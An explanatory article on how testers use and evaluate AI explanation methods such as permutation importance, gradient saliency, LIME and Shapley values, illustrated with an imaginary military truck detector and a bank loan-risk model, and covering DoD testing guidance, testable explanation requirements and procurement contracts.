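# Using explanation methods in the test and evaluation of AI systems

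## What testers do, and why they want explanations

Test and evaluation is the work of finding out what a system does, where it fails and whether it is fit for a stated use. Testing means running the system under known conditions and recording what happens, and evaluation means judging the system from those measurements. Engineers have long worked this way on aircraft, radios and ordinary software. For artificial intelligence (AI), they have added a newer tool, the explanation method, which is any procedure that gives an account of why a model produced an output. A good explanation method lets a tester who already knows that an answer was right find out what the answer depended on.

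The model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "truck". In machine learning, a training process runs through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the rules for turning inputs into outputs. Vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters and language models billions, and people generally can't read any meaning from them.

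This section uses the US Department of Defense's terms because the department publishes much of its testing guidance. It illustrates them with an imaginary drone camera whose model picks out military trucks.

### From the workbench to the field

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system. *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DT&E)*, from the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), defines it as deliberately exercising components or systems, real or virtual, to learn their capabilities and limitations. For the drone, testers would run the model on stored photographs, then in a simulator, then on a flying aircraft, and report each fault to the engineers while they can still fix it.

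Operational testing puts the system in the hands of the people who will use it, under conditions close to the real ones. The Department of Defense's rules for testing AI this way are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. They must also measure whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, even outside its expected range of performance, and whether users notice when it misbehaves and react in time. The manual also lists interpretability, meaning how far humans can interpret the model's decisions, as a measure. It concentrates on models that learned from examples with known right answers, and it leaves out generative AI, which writes text or makes images, until test procedures for it mature.

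Under the same manual, test organisations support the monitoring of systems once they are in service. They watch for incoming data that drift from the data the model was built on, and support a return to an earlier version if performance worsens. It is less certain that programs follow through. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, of ten officials involved in ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey is evidence that this gap exists, but very weak evidence of how common it is, because the department has more than 300 AI projects and some of these ten were at an early stage.

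The people who judge the results are also scarce. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had reduced the capacity of the office that oversees operational testing for 173 weapon programs. Some of the remaining staff said they now had programs outside their expertise.

The stages overlap more than you would expect from their names. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urge testers to stop treating a test as a single event and to start gathering evidence when a program writes its first requirements. Their slides for the department's developmental testing office, *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, include a checklist for those requirements, with one item on interpretable and explainable models and another on how to swap a model out for retraining. If a program has no procedure for the swap, the tester should ask for a live demonstration of a swap.

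### Why test cases run short

No tester tries every case, whether or not the system uses AI. An aircraft can fly at infinitely many altitudes, so a test team flies it at a few and infers how it will behave at the others. This works because behaviour usually changes smoothly between tested altitudes, and engineers know to look for exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that any large system can be tested comprehensively only if someone can describe the range of good performance well enough to reason from the tested points to the untested ones.

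Machine learning has no theory that supplies such a description. A greyscale photograph of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take about 10^24,082 different forms, but the number of possible inputs matters less than how a model behaves between the tested ones. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), the fullest official account of the problem, calls machine-learning models brittle because a very small change in the input, sometimes one that no human could detect, can produce a sharply different output. Failures are therefore scattered throughout the operating range rather than confined to its edge, and the standard statistical plans for choosing test points tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. Brittleness also makes repeated tests unreliable, since a team in the field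 can never recreate exactly the same input.

Test scores are still informative. Suppose the truck model errs on 2 percent of 10,000 photographs that testers drew at random from the conditions of use. Testers can then estimate that its true error rate under those conditions is between roughly 1.7 and 2.3 percent, however many photographs are possible. But the estimate is no longer reliable if the conditions change, and it does not identify which photographs the model will get wrong. Both limitations matter a good deal if an opponent is choosing where to park the trucks.

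Developers also update these models often, and each retraining on new data changes performance, sometimes slightly and sometimes a lot. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, nobody can generally predict the kind or size of the change. The operational testing manual tells planners to allow for repeated training runs producing different models even when the inputs are identical. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and it is uncertain how much of it will hold for the next.

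In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI program and an invented conventional one through the planning steps of the US defense department's main route for buying software, checking what the rules required of the program office at each step. They found that direction was weak or absent on what should trigger retraining and how to manage declining performance. Supplementary guidance filled only part of the gap.

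Testers have other ways to learn more from a limited number of test cases. They can search for inputs that break the model, using each result to choose the next input to try. They can sometimes prove mathematically that no input in a whole region will produce a dangerous output. The guidebook's example is a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons (the small computing units that make up the model), but a large language model is orders of magnitude larger.

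### Right for the right reasons

The Department of Defense writers make the main argument for explanations. Test cases cover so little of what a model may encounter that it can do well on them by luck, so people who have to rely on it need assurance that it decides "for the right reasons". In a later passage on contracts, they add that using test results to predict performance in other conditions depends on knowing whether the model's reasons were right, which acceptable outcomes alone do not show.

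Shortcuts are a more serious problem than luck, which a bigger test set exposes. Testers use the term for a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in use. Suppose the military trucks in the training data were photographed mostly on dirt tracks, and the civilian ones mostly on paved roads. A model can learn to separate the two groups by road surface instead of by the trucks themselves. It would still score well on more photographs from the same collection, but on a drone over a city, it could mistake military trucks on paved roads for civilian ones.

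Spelled out, the reasoning that explanations are supposed to support has two premises. The model was right in testing because it relied on some feature, such as the shape of the truck. That feature will still go with the right answer in the new conditions. If both hold, good test results are a reason to expect good results in the new place as well. An explanation can speak only to the first premise. The second is a claim about trucks and cities, and it needs somebody who knows about trucks and cities. (Even with both premises in hand brittleness remains, so the conclusion is an expectation and well short of a proof.)

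A tester could reasonably collect photographs from cities instead of looking for the model's reasons, and the independent data set in the operational manual is meant to do something similar. This works only for the conditions that somebody thought of. A tester can use evidence that the model responds to the road surface to decide which conditions to consider next, possibly while the program can still change the training data.

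### Visibility and the assurance package

Section 3.5 of the Department of Defense guidebook covers all this under the term "visibility". Visibility into a model is access to information about how it reaches its outputs. Ideally, it lets people outside the development team understand what causes those outputs and when the model deserves trust for its intended purpose. Visibility is sufficient when the people concerned can judge performance, reliability and generalisation (how well the model handles data it has not seen before) as far as their decision requires.

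Explanation methods are one of several ways to gain visibility into an AI system. The guidebook covers attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and tools that record a model's behaviour while it runs. It also includes a technique from ordinary software testing for cases where nobody can say what the correct output is. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks that it does. For example, a model that labels a colour photograph as a truck should give the same label when the photograph is converted to grey. Documentation also provides visibility. A "model card" records what the model is for and where it is known to fall short, and a "data card" describes where the training data came from.

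All of this contributes to the assurance package, defined as a collection of arguments that a system is sufficiently trustworthy for its intended use. Trustworthiness here means that the model, when used correctly, dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The contents of the package depend on whose trust the program needs, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the available evidence can justify. For the truck detector, it might include error rates on data the developers never saw, the results of a search for failures, evidence that the model responds to vehicles and not to roads, and a trial with drone operators. The explanation is one part of this evidence, and it mostly helps testers judge whether the rest will still apply in a new setting.

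The guidebook is advice and has limited authority. The testing office states on its web page that approved policy on AI is not yet available and refers readers to the guidebook in the meantime. In November 2025, Lugo and Davis compiled an inventory of the documents a program office may use when buying software, and the guidebook is not on it.

The February 2025 text calls itself an initial release and promises more on generative AI. In a public webinar in June 2025, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited people to take part in a second version. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed that September. The second version does not seem to have come out as of December 2026. The Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page still listed the original in February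 2026, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page had no new announcements in April. The operational manual may change sooner, because DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, committed to overhauling its policy, guidance and manuals in its *2025 Annual Report*.

### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one good

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them. For example, the rule "call it a military truck if it is longer than six metres and has more than two axles" is a complete model, though a poor one, and anyone who reads it knows exactly why it gave each answer. Short decision trees and simple point scores work the same way, but a tree with ten thousand branches is too large for anyone to understand, even though every branch can be inspected. A post hoc explanation is made after the model, for a model that nobody can read directly. Attributions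 are the usual example.

The difference matters to a tester because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Readable models avoid that risk and suit problems with a modest number of meaningful inputs, such as a table of engine temperatures and pressures. For photographs and free text, developers mostly use large neural networks, so their testers must either work with post hoc explanations or have no explanation at all.

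People praise explanations for several qualities that are easy to confuse. Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Usefulness is whether people do a stated task better with the explanation than without it.

The truck detector shows how much the first two can differ. An analyst asks for an explanation of one correct answer and gets the photograph back with a coloured overlay, brightest over the cab and the cargo bed. The analyst is satisfied because a human would look there too. But the overlay misrepresents what the model relied on. If the analyst paints the truck out of the picture, the model still classifies it as "military truck", and if the analyst replaces the dirt road with asphalt, the classification changes. This can happen with any method that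 responds mainly to strong outlines, because it will highlight the truck whatever the model relied on. A faithful overlay would have highlighted the road, and the analyst might well have thought the tool was broken.

An explanation can be accurate or persuasive without being useful. An accurate explanation that lists forty numbers doesn't help an operator who has two seconds to decide. A persuasive one can make operators worse at their job if it leads them to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have questioned. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers look at whether users can interpret the system's decisions and whether they have confidence in the system. This is a weakness in the manual, because the false overlay would probably do well on both measures.

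In test and evaluation, explanations are both evidence about the system and something that testers must test. Section 3.5 of the guidebook covers their use as evidence. It names methods, describes how each works and states that each can generate evidence for an assurance package, but it gives no procedure for finding out whether a given explanation is true of the model it describes. An engineer can calibrate a thermometer by putting it in boiling water, because the correct reading is known. Testers rarely have a known answer to check an explanation against, since if they already knew what the model relied on, they would not need the explanation. One way to create a known answer is to train a model with a deliberately planted shortcut and see whether the method finds it.

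## Writing an explanation requirement that can be tested

Before testers can judge an explanation, they need a requirement that states what it has to achieve. A requirement is testable only if some possible test result would show that the system had failed to meet it. "The system shall be explainable" is not testable, because a supplier could attach a coloured chart to every output and claim to have met the requirement, and the tester would have no grounds to disagree.

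Take an imaginary bank that is buying a model to screen loan applications. The model has three inputs: the applicant's income, existing debt and postcode. Its output is a default-risk score, an estimate in percent of how likely the applicant is to fail to repay. A loan officer reads the application and the score and decides whether to lend. The bank's first draft of a requirement is vague:

> The system shall give clear and meaningful explanations so that loan officers understand and trust its scores.

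Two loan officers could disagree about whether an explanation is clear, and neither would be wrong. Including "trust" in the requirement is harmful, because an officer who trusts a mistaken score may make a bad loan while the system still meets the requirement.

Explanation requirements are often drafted too vaguely to test. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) asked 18 software developers to rate explanation requirements based on app reviews. Of those written with a language model's help, the one developers found least useful for development called for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts of the interface confused people, when an explanation should appear or how anyone would check that it had worked.

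In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck write explanation requirements for a driver-assistance feature and then review them. The practitioners disagreed from the start about what an explanation was. By the review stage, they were often discussing the wording of the requirements instead of whether the explanations would help anyone make a decision. These are early findings from one company.

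A template removes some of the vagueness. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) requires a system to be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to a stated subject. This follows the argument in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) that no system is explainable in itself, only in certain aspects and to certain groups. The bank could write "explainable to loan officers, when they decide on an application, with respect to the risk score". This wording is better, but there is still no test that could show the system fails to meet it.

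Leue and colleagues therefore add that a good explanation must be correct and must measurably help people understand. They want correctness proved from a model of the system, which is reasonable for the smart coffee machine in their running example because engineers designed its logic. Nobody has such a proof for a model that learned from data, so a tester has to measure fidelity instead. To test whether an explanation measurably helps, the bank still has to settle who the explanation is for, what decision that person is making, what question the explanation must answer, what to compare it with, what to measure, and how large an improvement counts as a pass.

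### The person and the decision

*Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits to set out who uses explanations and for what. Its main example is a model that identifies police officers at risk of committing misconduct or using unjustified force in the coming year, so that the department can offer them counselling, training or different duties.

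Developers of such a model use explanations to find mistakes in it. For example, a department may not rule that a use of force was unjustified until long after the incident. If the training records include that ruling, the model learns from information it won't have in use. An explanation that ranks a case-status code as highly important can reveal this mistake. A developer can work with raw features like that code, but a senior police officer deciding whether to adopt the model needs the overall pattern in familiar terms, such as the number of past investigations.

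The internal-affairs staff who act on the list have to decide whether to trust the model's prediction for each name. Even a good model's predictions of rare events are often wrong. If 5 percent of homes contain lead hazards and 30 percent of the homes a model picks have them, the model is six times better than random inspection but still wrong about 70 percent of its picks. Staff also have to choose what to do. An explanation that points to a run of stressful dispatches might suggest lighter duties, although a factor that raises the score does not necessarily cause misconduct. The officer on the list wants to find errors in the record and learn what would lower the score.

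The researchers based this mapping on their own experience and offer it as a template for other fields. It transfers fairly easily to the bank.

| Person | Decision | What the explanation must answer | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model needs fixing | Does the score depend on something it shouldn't? | Share of deliberately planted faults found in a day |
| Approving official | Whether the bank should use the model | What generally raises and lowers scores? | Share of flawed models rejected and sound ones accepted |
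| Loan officer | Whether to rely on this score | What drove this score, and does it fit the rest of the file? | Cost of wrong lending decisions |
| Applicant | Whether to contest a refusal | Is a fact about me wrong, and what could I change? | Share of volunteers who spot an error planted in a practice file |

One explanation will rarely serve all four. "Debt added 12 points" may be enough for the loan officer, but it doesn't tell the applicant how much debt to pay off. A ranking that puts postcode last on average could reassure the official while hiding the few applicants for whom postcode decided the outcome. The bank should write a separate requirement for each person and, for applicants, check what the law already requires.

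### The question

Asking loan officers whether they want an explanation may not show what they need from one. Obaidi and colleagues point to a known problem, the "why-not mentality", in which people tend to say yes because the drawbacks don't occur to them. Their guideline for wording requirements leaves out correctness, although practitioners had ranked it among the most important properties, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement, even a precise and measurable one, reflects a real need.

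A Norwegian team nearly made this mistake while working on a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 months of the team's work. The developers assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked inside. When they asked, the clinicians couldn't say what they wanted, even when shown mock-ups. So the developers showed three clinicians only the risk score for real infants, always after the decision on further treatment, and waited for questions.

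The model's risk score for the first infant matched the clinicians' opinion, and they shrugged. For the second, the model put the risk at 1 percent, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and a specialist asked whether she could see what the estimate was based on. The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three agreed. The developers then built a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the high-risk parts. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part, saw a clenched fist and explained that without other signs it was usually a coincidence.

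The model put the eighth infant's risk at 76 percent, but the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch.

Sporsem and colleagues call this an evaluative requirement, meaning that the system must let users test its output against their own judgement. The clinicians came to trust the model without an explanation of how it worked, but this finding is only about trust. The study had only nine infants and does not report who was right about the eighth. Two co-authors were also informants, and one of them may profit from the system. The graph shows when the risk estimate rose but not why. If the model had reacted to a blanket moving into view, the clinicians might still have found a clenched fist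 in the same five seconds and felt reassured. Sporsem and colleagues warn of such an "illusion of understanding".

The bank can copy the method more safely than the result. It would show a few loan officers a working score and watch what they do when a score surprises them. If they go back to the payslips and debt statements to look for an error, the explanation has to show which of the three inputs pushed the score up, so that they know what to check.

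### The comparison, the measure and the pass mark

To find out whether an explanation helps, a trial has to compare people who have the explanation with people who have the same information without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues sketch such a trial for a county mental health centre that can offer help to about 100 people a month who have recently been in jail. One group of clinicians would see each person's records, a second would also see a risk score, and a third would see both and an explanation. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the explanation.

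It is easy to leave out the middle group, which gets the model's predictions without explanations. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues found that anaesthetists better detected the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's predictions with explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the study compared them with anaesthetists who had no model, so the predictions alone might account for the improvement.

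The Department of Defense guidebook warns that comparisons can be ambiguous. For example, "detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. The bank should therefore specify that it will compare averages for similar officers on the same applications.

The measure should follow from the organisation's goal. The mental health centre wants to use its 100 places well, so the natural measure is the share of people chosen who really were at risk. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure for a bank because its two kinds of mistake cost different amounts. Suppose that lending to someone who defaults costs $5,000 and refusing a good borrower costs $500 in lost interest. Out of 1,000 applications, officers who see only the score lend to 20 people who default and refuse 100 good borrowers, which costs $150,000. Officers who also see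 the explanation lend to 16 who default and refuse 120 good borrowers, which costs $140,000. The officers with the explanation make more mistakes, 136 against 120, but their mistakes cost the bank nearly 7 percent less.

The pass mark is the smallest improvement that would justify the expense of the explanation, and the bank has to set it before anyone sees the results. At 5 percent, the requirement becomes:

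> The explanation shows loan officers how much income, debt and postcode each raised or lowered an applicant's risk score. The average cost of wrong decisions shall be at least 5 percent lower for officers who see the explanation than for similar officers who see the same applications and scores without it. The bank will test this with its own officers on past loans, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the saving must lie above zero.

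A supplier fails this requirement if the officers' decisions cost the same as before, even if the officers love the chart. The requirement includes a confidence interval because a difference of four bad loans, as in the example, could easily be luck. The real trial would therefore need far more decisions, and the bank should work out whether it can afford that many before it signs anything.

A trial that uses past loans also can't show how well officers would judge the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse, because the bank knows what happened only to applicants it lent to.

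Any chart might improve officers' decisions simply by making them slow down and think, so the bank also needs a separate requirement for the explanation's fidelity to the model. Another requirement should limit the extra minutes per application. Sporsem and colleagues found that checking a model's output against one's own judgement takes time, which may disappoint managers who bought the system to save time.

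### What the contract has to secure

None of this helps if the bank has no right to run the test. Suppliers may regard their training data and model details as trade secrets. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that testers advise during contract negotiations on how much longer or more expensive testing will be without each item. It also suggests that a buyer could invite bids at several levels of openness, which would show how much more suppliers would charge to disclose more.

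Public bodies in Europe can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), although it is a working document and not an official position. The clauses require the supplier to test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The transparency clause is much weaker. It requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable the Public Organisation to interpret the system's output", and the concrete measures go in an annex that the Commission left blank. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a blog post on the March 2025 update, criticises the accompanying commentary for giving little help with putting the clauses into practice. A buyer could use the blank annex for a requirement like the bank's.

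The access a buyer needs depends on the explanation method. Some methods only require running the model many times, for example on the same application with a different postcode. Others need white-box access, which is permission to inspect the model's internal numbers as well as its outputs. An optional clause in the European Commission document obliges the supplier to provide whatever is necessary to explain a particular output, including source code, data sets and the reasons for choosing the model. The list doesn't include the trained parameters, so a buyer who needs them should add them.

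Data rights matter because some faults are visible only in the training data. If the postcode records are ten years old, the bank will have trouble finding that out from scores alone. The bank should also ask how the supplier separated training data from test data. Under the European clauses, the buyer may use the supplier's data sets as far as the contract requires, but the parties can restrict this use in another annex, which is worth reading before signing.

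According to the Department of Defense guidebook, developers often remove a model's instrumentation (its recording tools) before delivery, so the contract has to require them to leave it in. The bank would want to record each application's inputs, score, explanation and model version, along with the officer's decision. The European clauses require the supplier to keep the logs under its control and hand them over when the contract ends, but real-time access is optional. They also allow an audit once a year or after any substantial modification. The bank could repeat the trial during these audits, since a retrained model may need a different explanation.

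Finally, someone has to provide the test participants. The guidebook notes that a contract may oblige the government to provide "typical end users" for trials, and that testers may need to measure how these users perform under heavy workload or stress. The bank would have to release loan officers from their normal work, including some from busy branches. If it doesn't budget for this, the supplier will probably test the explanation on its own staff, who know the model far better than loan officers do.

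## Choosing and computing an explanation

The bank requires an explanation that shows how much income, debt and postcode each raised or lowered an applicant's risk score. Several methods produce such numbers, but they measure different things, so they can give different results for the same applicant even when used correctly. The choice of method depends on the question to be answered and on how much access to the model the contract secured.

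| Method | What a tester can learn from it | Access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Which inputs the model's accuracy depends on overall | Running the model on cases with known outcomes | One pass through the test set per shuffle |
| Drop-column importance | How much accuracy a model would lose if built without an input | Training data and training code | One new training run per input |
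| Gradient saliency map | Which inputs would move this output most if they changed slightly | White-box | A few model runs |
| LIME | What simple formula approximates the model near this case | Running the model | Hundreds or thousands of runs |
| Shapley values | How much each input contributed to this output, compared with a reference | Running the model | Every combination of inputs, or a sample of them |
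| Counterfactual | What change would have produced a different decision | Running the model | Tens to thousands of runs |
| Prototypes | Which known cases the model treats as similar | Usually white-box, plus stored cases | One run per stored case, then a lookup |
| Readable model | How every output comes about | The model itself | Effort while building it |

### Importance over many cases

The official who approves the model wants to know which inputs it generally relies on. Permutation importance is one way to find out. The tester runs the model on past loans with known outcomes and records its error rate, then shuffles one column, say postcode, so that applicants get each other's postcodes, and runs the same model again. If the model misjudges 10 percent of the loans with the real postcodes and 16 percent with the shuffled ones, postcode has an importance of 6 percentage points. Because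 the shuffle is random, the tester repeats it and takes the average. With 10,000 loans, three inputs and ten shuffles per input, this requires 300,000 model runs on shuffled data, which takes little compute for a small model.

For drop-column importance, a developer deletes the postcode column from the training data, trains a new model and compares the two error rates. The procedure resembles the previous method, but the results can differ sharply when inputs carry overlapping information. If income largely predicts postcode, the new model can learn from income most of what the old one learned from postcode, so its error rate barely rises and postcode looks unimportant. The model that the bank is buying may still rely heavily on postcode.

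The Department of Defense guidebook defines drop-column importance, permutation importance and Shapley values all in terms of retraining the model, but common software mostly does not retrain the model. (The guidebook also calls the inputs "parameters", which elsewhere means the model's internal numbers.) The permutation function in scikit-learn, a widely used open-source library, reruns the same model on shuffled data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes an older method for computing Shapley values that trains a separate model for every combination of inputs, and a later one that fills in missing inputs with values from the training data and needs no retraining.

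A tester who has to judge a delivered model should generally not retrain it. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that the predictions of separately trained models are not based on the original one. Training runs also vary by chance, so part of any difference between the models is noise. With 20 inputs, the guidebook's version of Shapley values would require more than a million trained models. Retraining is the right approach for deciding whether to leave an input out altogether. If the bank wants to know whether it can do without postcodes, it should ask the supplier for a model built without them. The contract should state whether the method involves retraining, because "permutation importance" alone covers both versions.

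### Gradients and heatmaps

A developer or analyst working on the drone's truck detector often starts with one photograph. A gradient saliency map scores each pixel by how fast the output changes when the pixel's value changes slightly, which is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives by working backwards through the layers, so a map takes only about as much computation as a few model runs. The method requires white-box access, or at least an interface that returns gradients.

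A gradient measures only the effect of a small change in an input, so it can miss an input that matters. For example, a loan model's risk score might climb steeply as debt rises from $8,000 to $12,000 and then level off. For an applicant who owes $20,000, a small change in debt barely affects the score, so the gradient for debt is about zero, even though debt is a large part of why the score is high.

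Integrated gradients is a method that deals with this by starting from a reference input, such as an applicant with little debt, and moving to the actual input in small steps, adding up the gradients along the way. For input $i$ of case $x$, with reference $x'$ and model $f$, the attribution is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

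where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual case. The path crosses the steep stretch, so debt gets its credit, and the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, note that the method works only where the model has gradients. This rules out tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are popular for data in tables.

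A tester without white-box access can make a heatmap by covering parts of the image. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* demonstrates this with the saliency package of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which testers can use on models that locate objects in images. The software covers random parts of the image, runs the model on each altered copy and compares the results with the original detection. Areas that tend to make the detection worse when covered get high scores.

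A reasonable map of one image may take 1,000 or more runs. In the tutorial's example, a map of a detected person is noisy with 200 masks, but with 1,000 it highlights the face, arms and foot. Small objects need more masks. OpenTeams therefore advise using the tool on a few interesting images, such as ones where two models disagree. They also warn that the colour scale varies from map to map, so the same red can mean a strong effect in one and a weak effect in another.

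### Dividing up one score

The loan officer's question is also about a single case. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000, owes $20,000 and lives in a postcode where many past borrowers defaulted. The model estimates the risk at 70 percent. It estimates 20 percent for a reference applicant who earns $60,000, owes $5,000 and lives in a postcode with few defaults. The explanation has to divide the 50-percentage-point difference among the three inputs.

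The tester can run the model on every mixture of the two people:

| Values taken from the applicant (the rest from the reference) | Risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Income | 30 |
| Debt | 30 |
| Postcode | 40 |
| Income and debt | 40 |
| Income and postcode | 50 |
| Debt and postcode | 60 |
| All three | 70 |

Changing one input at a time does not divide the score difference correctly, because debt and postcode reinforce each other. Debt adds 10 points with the reference postcode and 20 with the applicant's. Replacing just one of the real applicant's inputs with its reference value lowers the score by 10 points for income, 20 for debt and 30 for postcode. These add up to 60, which is more than the total difference. Starting from the reference and replacing just one input with the applicant's value raises the score by 10, 10 and 20 points, which add up to 40, less than the total difference.

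The Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work, settles this by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be swapped in. Three inputs have six possible orders. Debt adds 10 points in the three orders where it comes before postcode and 20 in the three where it comes after, so its average is 15. Postcode adds 20 points when it comes before debt and 30 when it comes after, so its average is 25. Income always adds 10, and the three values sum to 50.

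The general formula groups the orders by which inputs are already in place:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$, $|S|$ is the size of that group, and $v(S)$ is the score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values. With three inputs, the weights are one third when $S$ is empty, one sixth when it has one member and one third when it has two. For debt, that gives

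$$\tfrac{1}{3}(30-20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(40-30) + \tfrac{1}{6}(60-40) + \tfrac{1}{3}(70-50) = 15$$

The bank needed eight scores. Each further input doubles the number, so 20 inputs need 1,048,576, and *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) puts the practical limit for most problems at 15 or 20. Beyond that, software samples some of the combinations or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) reports that methods tied to one kind of model are much faster, while those that work on any model involve chance. A tester who uses sampling should run it several times on the same applicant. If debt comes out at 12 one time and 18 the next, the loan officer shouldn't see either number.

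LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) generates many variations on the case, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. For a photograph, it creates the variations by blanking out patches of the picture. The slopes of the formula are the attributions. According to the guidebook, LIME works best when the output is a number rather than a category.

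If the tester weights the eight loan scores equally, the best-fitting formula starts at 17.5 and adds 10 for income, 15 for debt and 25 for postcode. These slopes match the Shapley values here, but the formula predicts 67.5 for an applicant whose real score is 70. If the tester gives more weight to mixtures that resemble the applicant, the slopes for debt and postcode move towards 20 and 30. The model does not determine how much weight to give them. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing the weights by rule of thumb, and derive the weights that reproduce the Shapley values. The resulting method is Kernel SHAP, one of a family they named SHAP.

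### What stands in for a missing input

Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that meet three conditions. The values must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get nothing, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its value must not fall. The proof starts from the table of scores, and somebody had to choose the reference applicant to fill in that table. It therefore doesn't show that a supplier's numbers are the right ones, though suppliers may cite it as if it did. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many ways of choosing give such different results that they make the uniqueness "meaningless". The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't help the bank choose a reference applicant.

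Suppose the bank keeps the reference's income and postcode but changes the debt to $20,000, the same as the applicant's. The new reference scores 30, so there are only 40 points to divide. Income still gets 10, postcode rises from 25 to 30, and debt falls from 15 to zero. Both sets of numbers are right, but the first explains why the applicant looks riskier than someone with little debt, and the second than someone equally indebted. An officer who isn't told which comparison the chart shows could easily conclude that the debt doesn't matter.

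Setting missing inputs to zero is often a mistake, because the explanation can then depend on how the developer coded them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that includes a person's sex. If the developer codes male as 0, being male contributes nothing to a man's score. If the developer codes male as 1, it contributes minus 10, even though the model and the man are the same. Using an average can also be odd, since the average of the two codes describes someone half male and half female. In pictures, the replacement value is the colour that covers the hidden patch. OpenTeams advise against using black by default, because a black patch hardly changes a picture of a white object on a dark background, and suggest the average grey of the data set instead.

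Many tools average over a sample of real cases instead of relying on one reference. With 100 past applicants as references, the bank's eight runs become about 700. The two main ways to draw the missing values differ in how they treat correlated inputs.

The marginal method draws missing values while ignoring the values the tool keeps. It can pair a very low income with an enormous debt, a combination that may be absent from the model's training data, so the model's score for it may be arbitrary. The conditional method draws only values that plausibly go with the kept ones. This avoids unrealistic applicants, but according to *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025), it takes more computation and can assign importance to inputs that have no influence on the model.

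For example, a model might ignore income and give a score of 40 to everyone in the north of a city and 20 to everyone in the south. Half the applicants live in the north, including all those with low incomes, so the average score is 30 and a low-income applicant scores 10 points above it. The marginal method attributes all 10 extra points to postcode. The conditional method attributes 5 to postcode and 5 to income, because knowing either one for this applicant is enough to predict a score of 40.

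Sundararajan and Najmi found this in a real model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of 442 patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to the data, all ten got identical credit. The noise made each measurement's value unique to one patient, so any single measurement was enough to identify the patient and thus the prediction.

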